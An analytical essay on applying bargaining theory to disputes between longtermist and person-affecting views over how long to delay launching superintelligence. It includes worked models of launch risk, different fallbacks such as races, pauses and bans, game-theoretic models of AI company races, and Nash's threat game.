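Distances like these are easy to reach when the two options are similar and the fallback is a disaster. Suppose a person with 90 percent credence in the longtermist view and 10 percent in the person-affecting view is choosing between two policies that give humanity a 99 and a 98 percent chance of survival. If the fallback is a race with a 70 percent chance of survival, it is 28 units below the worse policy. The person-affecting view then determines the choice, as long as the race is not also too bad on that view.

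A small error in judging how bad the race would be for people now alive could reverse the decision. One unit here is the difference in value between the two policies on the person-affecting view. If the race is two units below the worse policy on that view, the policy that the person-affecting view favours is certain to be chosen. If the race is three units below, the policy that the longtermist view favours has an 80 percent chance of being chosen.

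Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the result unsurprising, given theory 1's weak bargaining position, but add that this will not reassure anybody who finds it fanatical to follow a theory that is probably false. When people negotiate, someone desperate to avoid a breakdown tends to make large concessions. But a person choosing on her own is in no danger of a breakdown, and it is hard to see why she should give a theory less influence because it condemns something she was never going to do.

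### The objection to lotteries

Another objection applies to both solutions even if everyone accepts the fallback. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, considers an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Under both solutions, she should toss a coin. But if she satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, the value she places on the toss is the average of the values she places on the two possible results, so it cannot be higher than both. She might be indifferent between tossing the coin and handing over the item, but the solutions require her to strictly prefer the toss.

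The coin toss seems fairer, but Peitler replies that much of its appeal comes from other sources. People may enjoy having had a chance, a toss is a natural way to break a tie, and it prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. He asks us to imagine an unbiased arbitrator tossing the coin in secret, which removes these advantages. He also cites the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators decide clearly for one party in more than 94.5 percent of cases.

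Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a related objection with a case in which James is dividing a budget between poverty relief and animal welfare, and the theories he is unsure about disagree on which does more good. Suppose he has 70 percent credence that poverty relief does more good, the value of each cause is proportional to the money it gets, and the disagreement point combines each theory's worst outcome. The Nash solution is to divide the money 70 to 30, but the formula ranks this split equally with a lottery that has a 70 percent chance of giving the whole budget to poverty relief and a 30 percent chance of giving it all to animal welfare. They doubt that people who want to divide the money would be equally happy with the lottery.

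The objection is more serious for one person choosing between moral theories than for a treaty between governments. A treaty has no single author whose preferences must be consistent, and each government might reasonably prefer a lottery to giving in. The objection also matters less if there are intermediate launch dates that both views prefer to a lottery over the extremes, since neither solution would then select that lottery.

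Peitler's alternative, the *relative utilitarian* solution, rescales each party's utility so that the disagreement point is 0 and the best outcome is 1, then maximizes the sum, with weights if necessary. This removes the strict preference for lotteries, but it still needs a fallback. On a straight-line frontier with equal weights, every deal that both sides would accept is tied. If Ana has a weight of 0.6, she gets everything above Ben's fallback. Changing her own fallback then makes no difference, but raising Ben's by £20 gives him the full £20 more, compared with £12 under the Nash solution with the same weights.

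## A worked example: six fallbacks and the delays they produce

To find out how many years of delay the choice of fallback can add to a deal, we need to know how good each delay is on each view. The example below is an original illustration, and its numbers are not forecasts. It uses Bostrom's timing model for the person-affecting view. For the longtermist view, it follows a minimalist model that Binder published in 2021, which, as Bostrom describes it, trades off the background danger that builds up while humanity waits against the one-off danger of the launch.

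### The two utilities

In both halves, a launch after *t* years has a probability *p*(*t*) = 0.3e^(−0.1*t*) of killing everyone. An immediate launch therefore carries a 30 percent risk, and safety research removes about 9.5 percent of the remaining risk each year.

The person-affecting utility is the average number of years that people now alive can expect to live:

*P*(*t*) = 40(1 − e^(−*t*/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−*t*/40) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

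Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant rate of one in 40 per year until the launch and one in 1,400 per year afterwards. The first term is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch, which never exceeds 40. The second is the chance that the person is still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years a survivor can then expect to live.

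The longtermist utility is the chance that humanity reaches a good long-term future:

*L*(*t*) = e^(−0.001*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives other hazards until the launch, assuming those hazards carry a 0.1 percent risk of destroying it each year. A successful launch ends those hazards.

The two formulas are nearly the same. Apart from its small first term, *P* is proportional to the chance that a given person lives to see a successful launch, and *L* is the chance that humanity does. The moral disagreement in this model arises entirely from the difference in the risk of dying during each year of waiting, which is 2.5 percent for a person now alive and 0.1 percent for humanity.

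### The delays worth bargaining over

*P* is highest after 4.3 years, at 1,016 life-years. *L* is highest after 34.1 years, at 95.7 percent. The simplest way to derive both dates is to find how much launch risk justifies another year of waiting. This threshold is about 19 percent on the person-affecting view and 1 percent on the longtermist view, the same as in the earlier toy calculation, because it does not depend on the initial risk. Under Binder's condition, the second date comes when the chance of a successful launch is growing, in proportional terms, only as fast as the background danger accumulates.

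Every delay between the two dates is efficient, because any change of date within that range raises one utility and lowers the other. At a delay of five years, waiting longer raises *L* by about 0.9 of a percentage point for each life-year the living lose. The gain falls to 0.09 of a point at ten years and 0.003 at thirty. Because the gain per life-year keeps shrinking, some single date in between is always better than a lottery over an early date and a late one.

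### One row in full: launching now

Suppose that without a deal, somebody launches immediately. The disagreement point is then 980 life-years and a 70 percent chance of a good future. People now alive do at least that well with any delay up to 9.9 years, so the efficient deals acceptable under both views have delays of 4.3 to 9.9 years.

Within those limits, the living could gain at most 36 life-years, and the longtermist side could gain at most 18 percentage points. The table shows how much of its maximum gain each side gets from four possible deals.

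| Delay (years) | Gain in life-years | Gain in chance of a good future (points) | Product of the gains | Share of largest possible gain (living, longtermist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 35.4 | 11.4 | 403 | 98%, 63% |
| 5.8 | 33.0 | 12.7 | 420 | 92%, 71% |
| 6.7 | 28.5 | 14.1 | 401 | 79%, 78% |
| 8.0 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 300 | 53%, 88% |

The product of the gains peaks at a delay of 5.8 years, which is the Nash solution. At that point, further delay reduces the gain of the living by about 12 percent per year and raises the longtermist gain at about the same rate. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which equalizes the shares in the last column, is a delay of 6.7 years. Each side then gets about 79 percent of its largest possible gain.

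### The six fallbacks

The other five rows work the same way. In the reckless race, developers skip precautions and launch at once, with a 60 percent risk of killing everyone. The two trajectories and the pause each end in a launch, with the risk *p*(*t*) gives for that date. A permanent ban leaves people now alive with their ordinary 40 remaining years, and its longtermist value is zero because other hazards would eventually end humanity.

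| Fallback | Life-years | Chance of a good future | Nash delay (years) | Kalai–Smorodinsky delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 980 | 70% | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Reckless race | 560 | 40% | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| Two-year trajectory | 1,007 | 75% | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Ten-year trajectory | 979 | 88% | 10 | 10 |
| 50-year pause | 429 | 94.9% | 30.5 | 28.7 |
| Permanent ban | 40 | 0% | 9.7 | 11.9 |

In this model, the choice of fallback affects the delay more than the choice of bargaining solution does. Changing the fallback moves the Nash delay by as much as 25 years, while switching from one solution to the other changes the delay by at most about two and a quarter years. The launch risk at the agreed date ranges from 18 percent when the fallback is the two-year trajectory to 1.4 percent when it is the 50-year pause.

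A permanent ban is a weaker fallback for the longtermist side than a 50-year pause, even though nothing is slower. The ban produces a delay of under ten years, compared with more than thirty for the pause. If failure to agree leads to a ban, both sides lose almost everything, so neither has much of an advantage in the bargain. The pause is very bad only for people now alive, who would lose more than half of the years they could have had. On the longtermist view, it falls less than one percentage point short of the best possible outcome. The longtermist side will therefore accept no delay shorter than 23.8 years, while people now alive would gain from any efficient deal.

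The pause is better than the ban on both views, but replacing the ban with the pause as the fallback makes the Nash outcome much worse for people now alive. Their expected life-years fall from 982 to 666, while the chance of a good future rises from 88 to 96 percent.

The race also has an odd effect, because raising its risk from 30 to 60 percent lengthens the agreed delay from 5.8 years to 9.0. Although a race is terrible on the longtermist view, the added danger leads the living to concede more, because their gain from a deal becomes thirteen times as large, while the longtermist gain becomes less than four times as large. An immediate launch at 30 percent risk is nearly as good for the living as their favourite date, so a deal gains them only about 33 life-years, and each life-year they give up for further delay is 3 percent of that gain. At 60 percent risk, a deal gains them about 429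 life-years, and each one they give up is only 0.2 percent of the gain. The effect soon levels off, as even a race that was certain to kill everybody would give a delay of 9.9 years.

The ten-year trajectory is already on the Pareto frontier, so the bargaining solution is the same as the fallback. This is true of every trajectory between 4.3 and 34.1 years. If a forecaster predicts a launch in 12 years, for example, the formula returns 12. Bargaining theory only adds a check here that the forecast falls inside the efficient range.

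Below that range, a slower trajectory shortens the agreed delay. Moving the fallback from an immediate launch to one in two years improves the fallback on both views, but it cuts the most the living can gain over it from 36 life-years to 9. They then have less reason to accept a long delay, so the Nash date falls from 5.8 years to 5.1. When the trajectory reaches 4.3 years, the Nash date is also 4.3 years, and from there the two rise together.

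### What happens when the numbers change

The ban row assumes that a future without superintelligence is worth nothing, which many longtermists would reject. If humanity could find other ways to protect itself, and such a future were worth half as much as a good one with superintelligence, the Nash delay would rise from 9.7 years to 13.6. If it were worth nine-tenths as much, the delay would be about 26 years, close to the result for the 50-year pause. The more the longtermist side values a future without superintelligence, the more it gains from having a ban as the fallback.

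The next table shows the Nash delay in years when either the starting risk or the background hazard changes and everything else stays the same, including the 60 percent risk in the race.

| Assumption | Launch now | Reckless race | 50-year pause | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 5.8 | 9.0 | 30.5 | 9.7 |
| Starting risk of 10% | 0 | 0 | 18.0 | 0 |
| Starting risk of 50% | 12.7 | 13.6 | 36.5 | 14.8 |
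| Background hazard of 0.01% a year | 5.9 | 9.3 | 50 | 10.0 |
| Background hazard of 1% a year | 5.6 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 7.1 |

Raising the starting risk from 30 to 50 percent delays both ideal dates by about five years and leaves them just under thirty years apart. With a starting risk of 10 percent, launching at once is best for people now alive, and it is also the Nash solution for three of the four fallbacks. (When the fallback is a reckless race, the solution is still a careful launch with a 10 percent risk.) Only the pause fallback gives the longtermist side enough advantage to secure a delay.

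The background hazard has little effect in most columns, but it determines how good the 50-year pause is. If other dangers carry a 1 percent annual risk of human extinction, the best delay on the longtermist view is only about 12 years, and a 50-year pause leaves humanity with a 61 percent chance of a good future. The pause is then bad for both sides, and they agree on a delay of 8.8 years. If the hazard is a hundred times smaller, the best delay is 57 years, and the 50-year pause is efficient and becomes the deal. The most extreme number in the main table is also the least robust, since it depends on the background hazard, which nobody can measure well.

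The rate of safety progress affects how far apart the two sides are before bargaining. Doubling it brings the ideal launch date to about 5 years for the living and 20 years for the longtermists. Halving it makes an immediate launch best for the living, who may die before such slow research pays off, and pushes the longtermist date to about 55 years, since humanity can wait for centuries.

Safety research is unlikely to progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers have a finished system to study and test, followed by diminishing returns. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pauses of equal length that begin at different points on the same development path. In its analysis, stronger models can make safety research more productive during a later pause, and the findings are less likely to go out of date because less development remains.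 An early pause, however, protects people during the period before the later one would have started. In one scenario, a developer uses a 12-month lead to pause and moves research computing to safety, and safety knowledge then grows 2.16 times as fast as usual.

If timing matters this much, two policies with the same total delay can carry different risks at launch, and the safer one is better on both views. Because *t* measures only total delay, it can't distinguish between them. If the two sides bargained over when to pause as well as how long, they might find deals better for both than any in the tables above.

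### Bostrom's own results

Bostrom uses his model to find the best launch date for people now alive. He first compares launching at once with never launching. Launching raises life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below about 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years averages 42 years, compared with 40 years without a launch. If success would add only 20 years to a life, the threshold falls to 33 percent. In the forum discussion of the paper, Bostrom warns against treating 97 percent as an acceptable risk, because this version of the model leaves out too much.

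Once waiting can reduce the risk, the best delay is longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. For a starting risk of 50 percent, Bostrom's results are as follows:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay for people now alive |
|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Slow progress makes waiting pointless, and fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. Very long waits appear only when the starting risk is extreme. At 99 percent, with progress of 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is 58 years. (One published entry is wrong, as a forum commenter discovered by rerunning the calculation. With a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the best delay is about 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

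Bostrom then adds complications that partly cancel out. Discounting future years at 3 percent raises the 9.4-year delay to 11.3 years. Assuming life after a successful launch would be twice as good lowers it to 6.7, and allowing for the diminishing value of extra years brings it back up to 8.4. Giving priority to the worst-off, who include the old and the sick, generally favours an earlier launch.

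When safety progress speeds up after a system becomes available, the best policy is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the most elaborate version, developers test the system repeatedly, and the best policy is a rule for launching early if the tests go well and late if they don't. People holding the two views could also bargain over such a rule. In the illustration above, they would be negotiating a maximum launch risk between 1 and 19 percent.

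If the model's best delay is three years, running the model again a year later gives a best remaining delay of exactly two years, because the launch risk has fallen in the meantime. A commenter in the forum discussion had asked whether it would give three years again. People born during that year don't change the result, because the model gives everyone the same death rate.

Renegotiation can shorten an agreed delay. Suppose both sides agree on 5.8 years, with an immediate launch as the fallback, and reopen the talks after 4.3 years. Launching at once is now the best remaining option for the living, so no alternative would be better for both sides, and the fallback becomes the new deal. The longtermist side loses the last year and a half of delay unless the original agreement was binding.

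### What people now alive care about

*P*(*t*) counts only years of life. Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end. Haggstrom similarly doubts that an average person would accept a 95 percent, 20 percent, or even 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He regards it as paternalism to insist that people are confused about what they really want, and he does not favour such paternalism when it carries a high chance that everyone dies.

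Bostrom replies that concern for children and grandchildren does favour a later launch, but young people also have parents and grandparents who cannot wait, and he thinks the two concerns might roughly cancel out. He says the wish for humanity to survive belongs in the longtermist analysis he has put off.

The first reply is reasonable, though "roughly" covers a lot of uncertainty. The second implies that *P* describes only part of what living people want. Whether that is a defect depends on who is bargaining. If the parties are moral theories, the longtermist side already represents humanity's survival, and adding it to the other side would count it twice. But if the parties are groups of people, their utilities should reflect everything they care about, and *P* leaves out something that many of them would consider among the most important.

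We can add it by replacing *P*(*t*) with *P*(*t*) + *wL*(*t*), where *w* is the number of expected life-years that a person would give up to turn certain extinction into a certain good future. If *w* is 100, the best delay for people now alive rises only from 4.3 to 4.9 years. It rises to 7.1 years if *w* is 500 and to 9.4 years if *w* is 1,000. If the fallback is launching now, a *w* of 1,000 lengthens the Nash delay from 5.8 to 12.5 years.

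A commenter in the forum discussion found a much larger effect in Bostrom's model by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, this moved the best launch date from 8 months to 11 years. The same sacrifice in the illustration above would lengthen the delay from 4.3 years to 14.7. But this method, which the commenter calls crude, uses the whole tenth even if the last part of it adds little safety. To keep waiting until 14.7 years, a person would have to value humanity's survival at about 2,600 years of her own life, more than she could expect to live even after a perfect launch.

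The critics' objection to the 1,400 years is stronger. Few people plan their lives around the chance of living for centuries, and another commenter points out that society gives extreme longevity almost no priority. If a person values a successful launch as if it gave her 100 years instead of 1,400, her best delay is 9.2 years even if she cares about nobody else. If she also sets *w* at 100, it is about 16 years. A modest concern for humanity's survival has much more effect when it is weighed against 100 years instead of 1,400.

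Participants in the discussion disagreed about how strong that concern is in practice. One cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad. He also pointed to falling birth rates and to people's continued preference for cheap fuel over protecting the climate. Another replied that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if all those now alive went on to live happily. Both could be right, since people may care about human survival but not enough to give up much for it. The illustration requires the rate at which people would trade other things they value for human survival, which neither the survey nor the examples measure.

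## Unrestrained racing as the fallback, and the problem of threats

Many people expect developers and governments to race if nobody agrees to slow down. A simple argument makes that race the fallback:

1. The fallback is whatever would happen without an agreement.
2. Without an agreement, each developer and state would follow its own incentives.
3. Those incentives produce a race.

If this is right, the outcome of a race should be the baseline for measuring both moral views' gains. Game theorists have mostly studied the claim about incentives.

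### How self-interest can produce a race

A *non-cooperative equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each party, where no party could do better by changing its own choice alone. It is the usual prediction of what parties will do when they cannot make binding agreements.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game, devised by Domingos and Han, in which two competing AI companies each choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. The game lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe development pays more in every round, whatever the other company does. But when the game ends, a company may lose everything it has earned, and this is more likely the more often it chose unsafe development.

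*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives formulas for the average payoffs of companies that make the same choice in every round. The table shows the payoffs these formulas give at three levels of risk, meaning the chance that a company loses everything if it is always unsafe.

| This company / its rival | Risk of 30% | Risk of 70% | Risk of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
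| Safe / safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe / unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe / safe | 85.1 | 36.5 | 6.1 |
| Unsafe / unsafe | 47.6 | 20.4 | 3.4 |

At a risk of 30 percent, unsafe development earns a company more whether its rival is safe (85.1 instead of 59) or unsafe (47.6 instead of 5.4). Both companies therefore race and earn 47.6 each, although they would have earned 59 each by developing safely, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At 70 percent, each company does best by copying the other, so mutual safety and mutual racing are both equilibria. At 95 percent, safe development is better whatever the rival does. The first case gives way to the second at a risk of about 52 percent, and the second to the third at about 92 percent.

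A company that fails in this game loses only its own money, but an AI catastrophe would destroy its rival too. If a failure by either company ruined both, the boundaries would stay where they are, because a careful company removes only the risk it creates itself. But a race would be much worse for both companies. At a 70 percent risk of failure, each would earn about 6 instead of 20.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the arms race between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the level of risk. Each economy's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) slows the growth of capability, an economy that does more of it than its rival becomes less secure, so both cut it to a minimum. But the race follows from assuming that economies care only about relative strength, since the security formula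 includes no loss from a catastrophe.

### When self-interest favours restraint

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) restores the risk of catastrophe. Two states each choose to race or pause, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A safe victory scores 1. In a winner-takes-all contest, a safe defeat scores 0 and a catastrophe scores −*C*, so *C* is the gap between defeat and catastrophe as a multiple of the gap between victory and defeat.

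For two equally matched states that are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas give racing as the only equilibrium if *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, both states prefer a mutual pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if its rival races. Doubling the measure of technological uncertainty lowers the boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins.

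The result is different if one state is well ahead. Suppose it would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both paused. It then pauses whatever its rival does once *C* exceeds about 1.4, but the weaker state keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, only the weaker state races if there is no deal. Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most tempting when the states are almost evenly matched. This fits a worry that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expressed to ChinaTalk about a race between an equally matched United States and China.

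In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. While the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing is an equilibrium when this risk is low or moderate, and *pacing* is an equilibrium when it is moderate or high. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and a firm that gets too far ahead of safety pauses.

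Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year, and safety advances at half the top speed of development. If the firms start level with each other and with safety, pacing gives up five percentage points of growth. Pacing is better for both firms if racing would carry a disaster risk of more than about 5 percent a year. They might still race, because each could expect the other to. Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

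Fudenberg and Koh also show that the prospect of a later race can give firms a reason to hold back now, even if the race never happens. In that case, the outcome without an agreement is restraint, and a race is what would follow if that restraint broke down.

### What the laboratories' leaders say

These models differ on whether a race is inevitable mainly because their assumptions differ about how bad a catastrophe would be for the racers. Laboratory leaders' public statements are some evidence of what they believe, although they have commercial reasons for making them.

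In September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The occasion was an essay by Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. It proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but wrote that the other steps would need coordination. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

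One would expect this if racing and restraint are both equilibria and each company will slow down if the others do, but also in a prisoner's dilemma, where every company has reason to praise restraint and then race. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but their presence does not slow it down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the companies could in theory slow down at any time. The obstacles it lists include competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and a White House that does not want to lose its lead over China.

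Better evidence would be a company giving something up before its rivals did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract staff and rivals copy them to compete. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If he is right, competition produces some restraint as well as haste. But he also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

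### Why a race may be the wrong baseline

Even if competition pushes developers to go faster, some existing laws would still apply to them if talks failed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the present situation as an outright race for market share but insists that none of it is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. Some companies have also already paused work without a treaty. The argument from incentives therefore supports a race under existing rules more than an unrestrained one.

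It is also unclear how a disagreement between the two moral views could cause a race. The racers are firms and states, which compete for customers, investors and military power. On both the person-affecting view and the longtermist view, who wins matters only because of the effects on living people or on the long-term future. Whether the two views are reconciled would therefore not determine whether firms and states race.

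Suppose the two sides agree on a nine-year delay. If developers can ignore the agreement, the race continues, and a nine-year delay was never in the feasible set. If the two sides can enforce the delay, they have some power over developers, and we have to ask why they would use none of it if they failed to agree. Racing fits best as a fallback when the two sides can restrain developers together but not separately. Two political parties might be in this position if neither had enough seats to pass a law alone. For one person torn between the views, racing is a fallback only in the sense that other people may race while she decides.

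A race remains unattractive on either view. Both sides may have a lot to gain from a deal, as they did with the reckless race in the worked example, but the size of the gains does not determine whether a race is a fair point from which to measure them.

Suppose a burglar will take £90 from Ana and £30 from Ben unless they buy an alarm together for £20. The alarm saves them £100 overall, and the Nash solution gives each of them £50 of that. Ana must then pay for the whole alarm and give Ben £20. Ben ends up £20 better off than if there had been no burglar, because Ana had more to lose. Ana has good reason to accept if Ben will otherwise refuse to cooperate, but few people would call the division fair. The prospect of a race can similarly benefit whichever side minds racing less.

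### Nash's threat game

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends bargaining theory to cases where the parties can make threats. Each party first chooses what it will do if there is no deal. These choices determine the disagreement point, from which the parties bargain to the Nash solution. The *threat point* is a disagreement point at which neither party could improve its share of the deal by choosing a different no-deal action.

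An example in Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) shows how this differs from the ordinary equilibrium. The version below adds names for the players and their actions, and lists Ben's payoff first.

| | Ana cooperates | Ana competes | Ana attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ben cooperates** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Ben competes** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If they cannot make agreements, both compete and get 3 each. If they bargain from that point, the Nash solution is for both to cooperate and get 4 each.

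The outcome changes if Ana and Ben can choose their no-deal actions to influence the deal. If Ana says she will attack unless they reach a deal, Ben's best choice is still to compete, and the disagreement point becomes −3 for him and 2 for her. Attacking would lower Ana's payoff by one unit compared with competing, but it would lower Ben's by six. Measured from this point, the Nash solution gives Ben a gain of 5.5 and Ana a gain of 2.75, which are the figures Treutlein reports. Their payoffs are 2.5 for Ben and 4.75 for Ana, so Ben does worse than he would have done with no agreement and no threats. They could achieve these payoffs with a lottery that gives a 75 percent chance of Ben cooperating while Ana competes and a 25 percent chance of both cooperating.

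Nash also derived this solution from axioms. One of them, in Treutlein's account, is that a party cannot benefit from having fewer actions available. Gaining a new way to harm the other side therefore never worsens a party's terms, and it may improve them.

### Promising to accelerate, or to block everything

With a straight-line frontier and equal weights, a threat benefits the side making it if it lowers the other side's fallback by more than its own. Suppose two political blocs each have a fallback utility of 0.4, so that each gets 0.5 from a deal. The bloc that favours speed threatens a crash programme unless it gets its way. If the programme would leave that bloc with 0.3 and the cautious bloc with 0, the first bloc's share of the deal rises to 0.65.

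The cautious bloc could respond by promising to block all development. If carrying out both promises would leave each bloc with 0, the deal goes back to 0.5 each. Neither bloc gains, but each would now lose 0.5 instead of 0.1 if they failed to agree.

It is not always obvious which threats would help. In the worked example, a more reckless race lengthened the agreed delay, so people who wanted speed would have weakened their own position by threatening one. A group with complete control over the fallback would not need to threaten harm. It could make its favourite launch date the fallback, and because that date is on the frontier, it would also be the agreed date.

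A threat also has to be credible. If talks between Ana and Ben fail, Ana does better by competing than by attacking, so Ben may doubt that she will attack. Treutlein therefore questions whether the threat point suits bargaining between humans, who often cannot bind themselves to such actions. Abreu and Pearce (2015) argue in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that this is less of a problem when the parties meet repeatedly and can make contracts. Governments and large AI companies deal with one another repeatedly. A company might also make its threat credible by paying for a crash programme before the talks begin.

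### Can a bargain ignore threats?

Treutlein suggests that rational parties should not give in to coercion or use a threatened outcome as the disagreement point. If Ana knows that Ben will bargain only from the ordinary equilibrium, she can accept 4 or carry out her attack and get 2, so she has no reason to threaten him. But this depends on her knowing his policy in advance. If she has already committed to attacking if he refuses, Ben gets 2.5 by giving in and −3 by refusing.

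An arbitrator, or a person weighing two moral theories, can ignore threats more safely because nobody will carry them out. But threats are hard to identify. Suppose a developer says that it will launch in two years unless it gets better terms. This is a prediction if it would have launched then anyway, and a threat if it would otherwise have waited five years. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* likewise finds little difference between extortion and an offer to trade, apart from the default we start from. To exclude threats from the disagreement point, we therefore need some idea of what the disagreement point would be without them.

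One test is what a party would do if it believed nobody would respond to its threats. A group that promises to block everything fails if it would rather see AI built than banned, and passes if it sincerely prefers a ban to every deal on offer. A company that races because racing is profitable also passes, however dangerous the race is for everybody else. Ignoring threats can therefore rule out a race started as a bargaining tactic, but not an ordinary commercial race.

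This test in effect makes the non-cooperative equilibrium the default. Treutlein finds this plausible when each party's actions contribute separately to everyone's payoffs, but sees a problem when there are more than two parties. In one example, the equilibrium gives two players 5 each and a third player 15. The first two could cooperate and get 8 each, which would leave the third with 5. No deal can give the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15, so the two would do better to leave the talks and cooperate on their own. Similarly, a chip manufacturer might profit from a race between two laboratories. If the race is the default, the manufacturer can claim compensation when the laboratories stop racing.

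Treutlein instead sets each party's default at the best payoff it could secure if the others cooperated among themselves in the efficient way that was worst for it. The others may pursue their own interests, but they may not hurt themselves to hurt that party. In the example, this lowers the third player's default from 15 to 5. With only two parties, however, each may still do what is best for itself, so a race can remain the default.

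### Bargaining rules that resist threats

Another approach is to change the bargaining rule so that each side gains less from making threats. Treutlein points to the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. In a bargaining problem, it uses the disagreement point only to limit how much each side can demand. Each side works out the best outcome it could get without making the other prefer no deal, and the solution must be at least as good for both as a coin toss between those two outcomes.

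In Ana and Ben's game, the coin toss is worth 3.5 to each of them even when the fallback is Ana's attack, so she can no longer push Ben down to 2.5. Making the attack ten times worse for him would not help her either, whereas under the Nash solution it would reduce his payoff to 2, the least he can get from any efficient deal. However, a problem can have several ROSE solutions, and the parties then have to choose between them.

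The rule is also less effective against conditional threats, in which a party will do harm only if the other refuses its demands. One example is a threat to accelerate AI development unless the other side gives in. Conditional threats can still benefit the party making them, although the reward depends on what that party stands to gain and not on how much harm it could do.

Parties who disagree about what is fair can also follow a procedure for reaching a deal. Suppose one of them thinks that 100 each is fair. It may accept 98 for itself, but only if the other side gets 99, and 96 only if the other side gets 98. The other side then never profits by demanding more than 100, and the two can still settle if their ideas of fairness differ slightly. If one side thinks a delay of five years is fair and the other thinks thirty, they may find no such deal and be left with whatever happens without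 one.

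## The current trajectory as the fallback

If the two sides fail to agree, AI development may carry on much as it does now, with the same competition, laws and occasional restraint. Anthropic described this fallback in June 2026, when it wrote that without a coordinated global slowdown, "we are left with the current situation" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The current trajectory has some advantages as a fallback. It already exists, so people can observe it instead of arguing about a hypothetical race or ban. It continues without anyone's consent, as a disagreement point should. People have also planned around it. Companies have paid for data centres, students have chosen careers, and some patients are hoping for treatments that AI might help to find.

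### Three readings of the status quo

"The status quo" could mean that capabilities stay where they are today, that today's rules stay in force while capabilities advance, or that events unfold as a good forecaster expects, including any new rules. The table shows what the formulas from the worked example give for each reading, assuming, for illustration, that superintelligence would arrive after three years under today's rules and after six with the expected new rules.

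| Reading | Life-years for people now alive | Chance of a good future | Nash delay (years) | Launch risk at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities frozen for good | 40 | 0% | 9.7 | 11% |
| Today's rules, launch after three years | 1,013 | 78% | 4.8 | 19% |
| Forecast with new rules, launch after six years | 1,012 | 83% | 6.0 | 16% |

Freezing capabilities permanently is equivalent to the permanent ban in the worked example, except that people would keep the AI they already have. Keeping it makes little difference to the deal. Even if existing AI doubled the remaining life expectancy of people now alive to 80 years, the Nash delay would fall only from 9.7 to 9.6 years. The main problem with this reading is that somebody would have to stop the developers to maintain a freeze, whereas the status quo was attractive as a fallback because it would continue by itself.

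The effects of existing rules can change even if the rules do not, because stronger models can trigger rules that weaker ones did not. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities, as Fortune (2026) reported.

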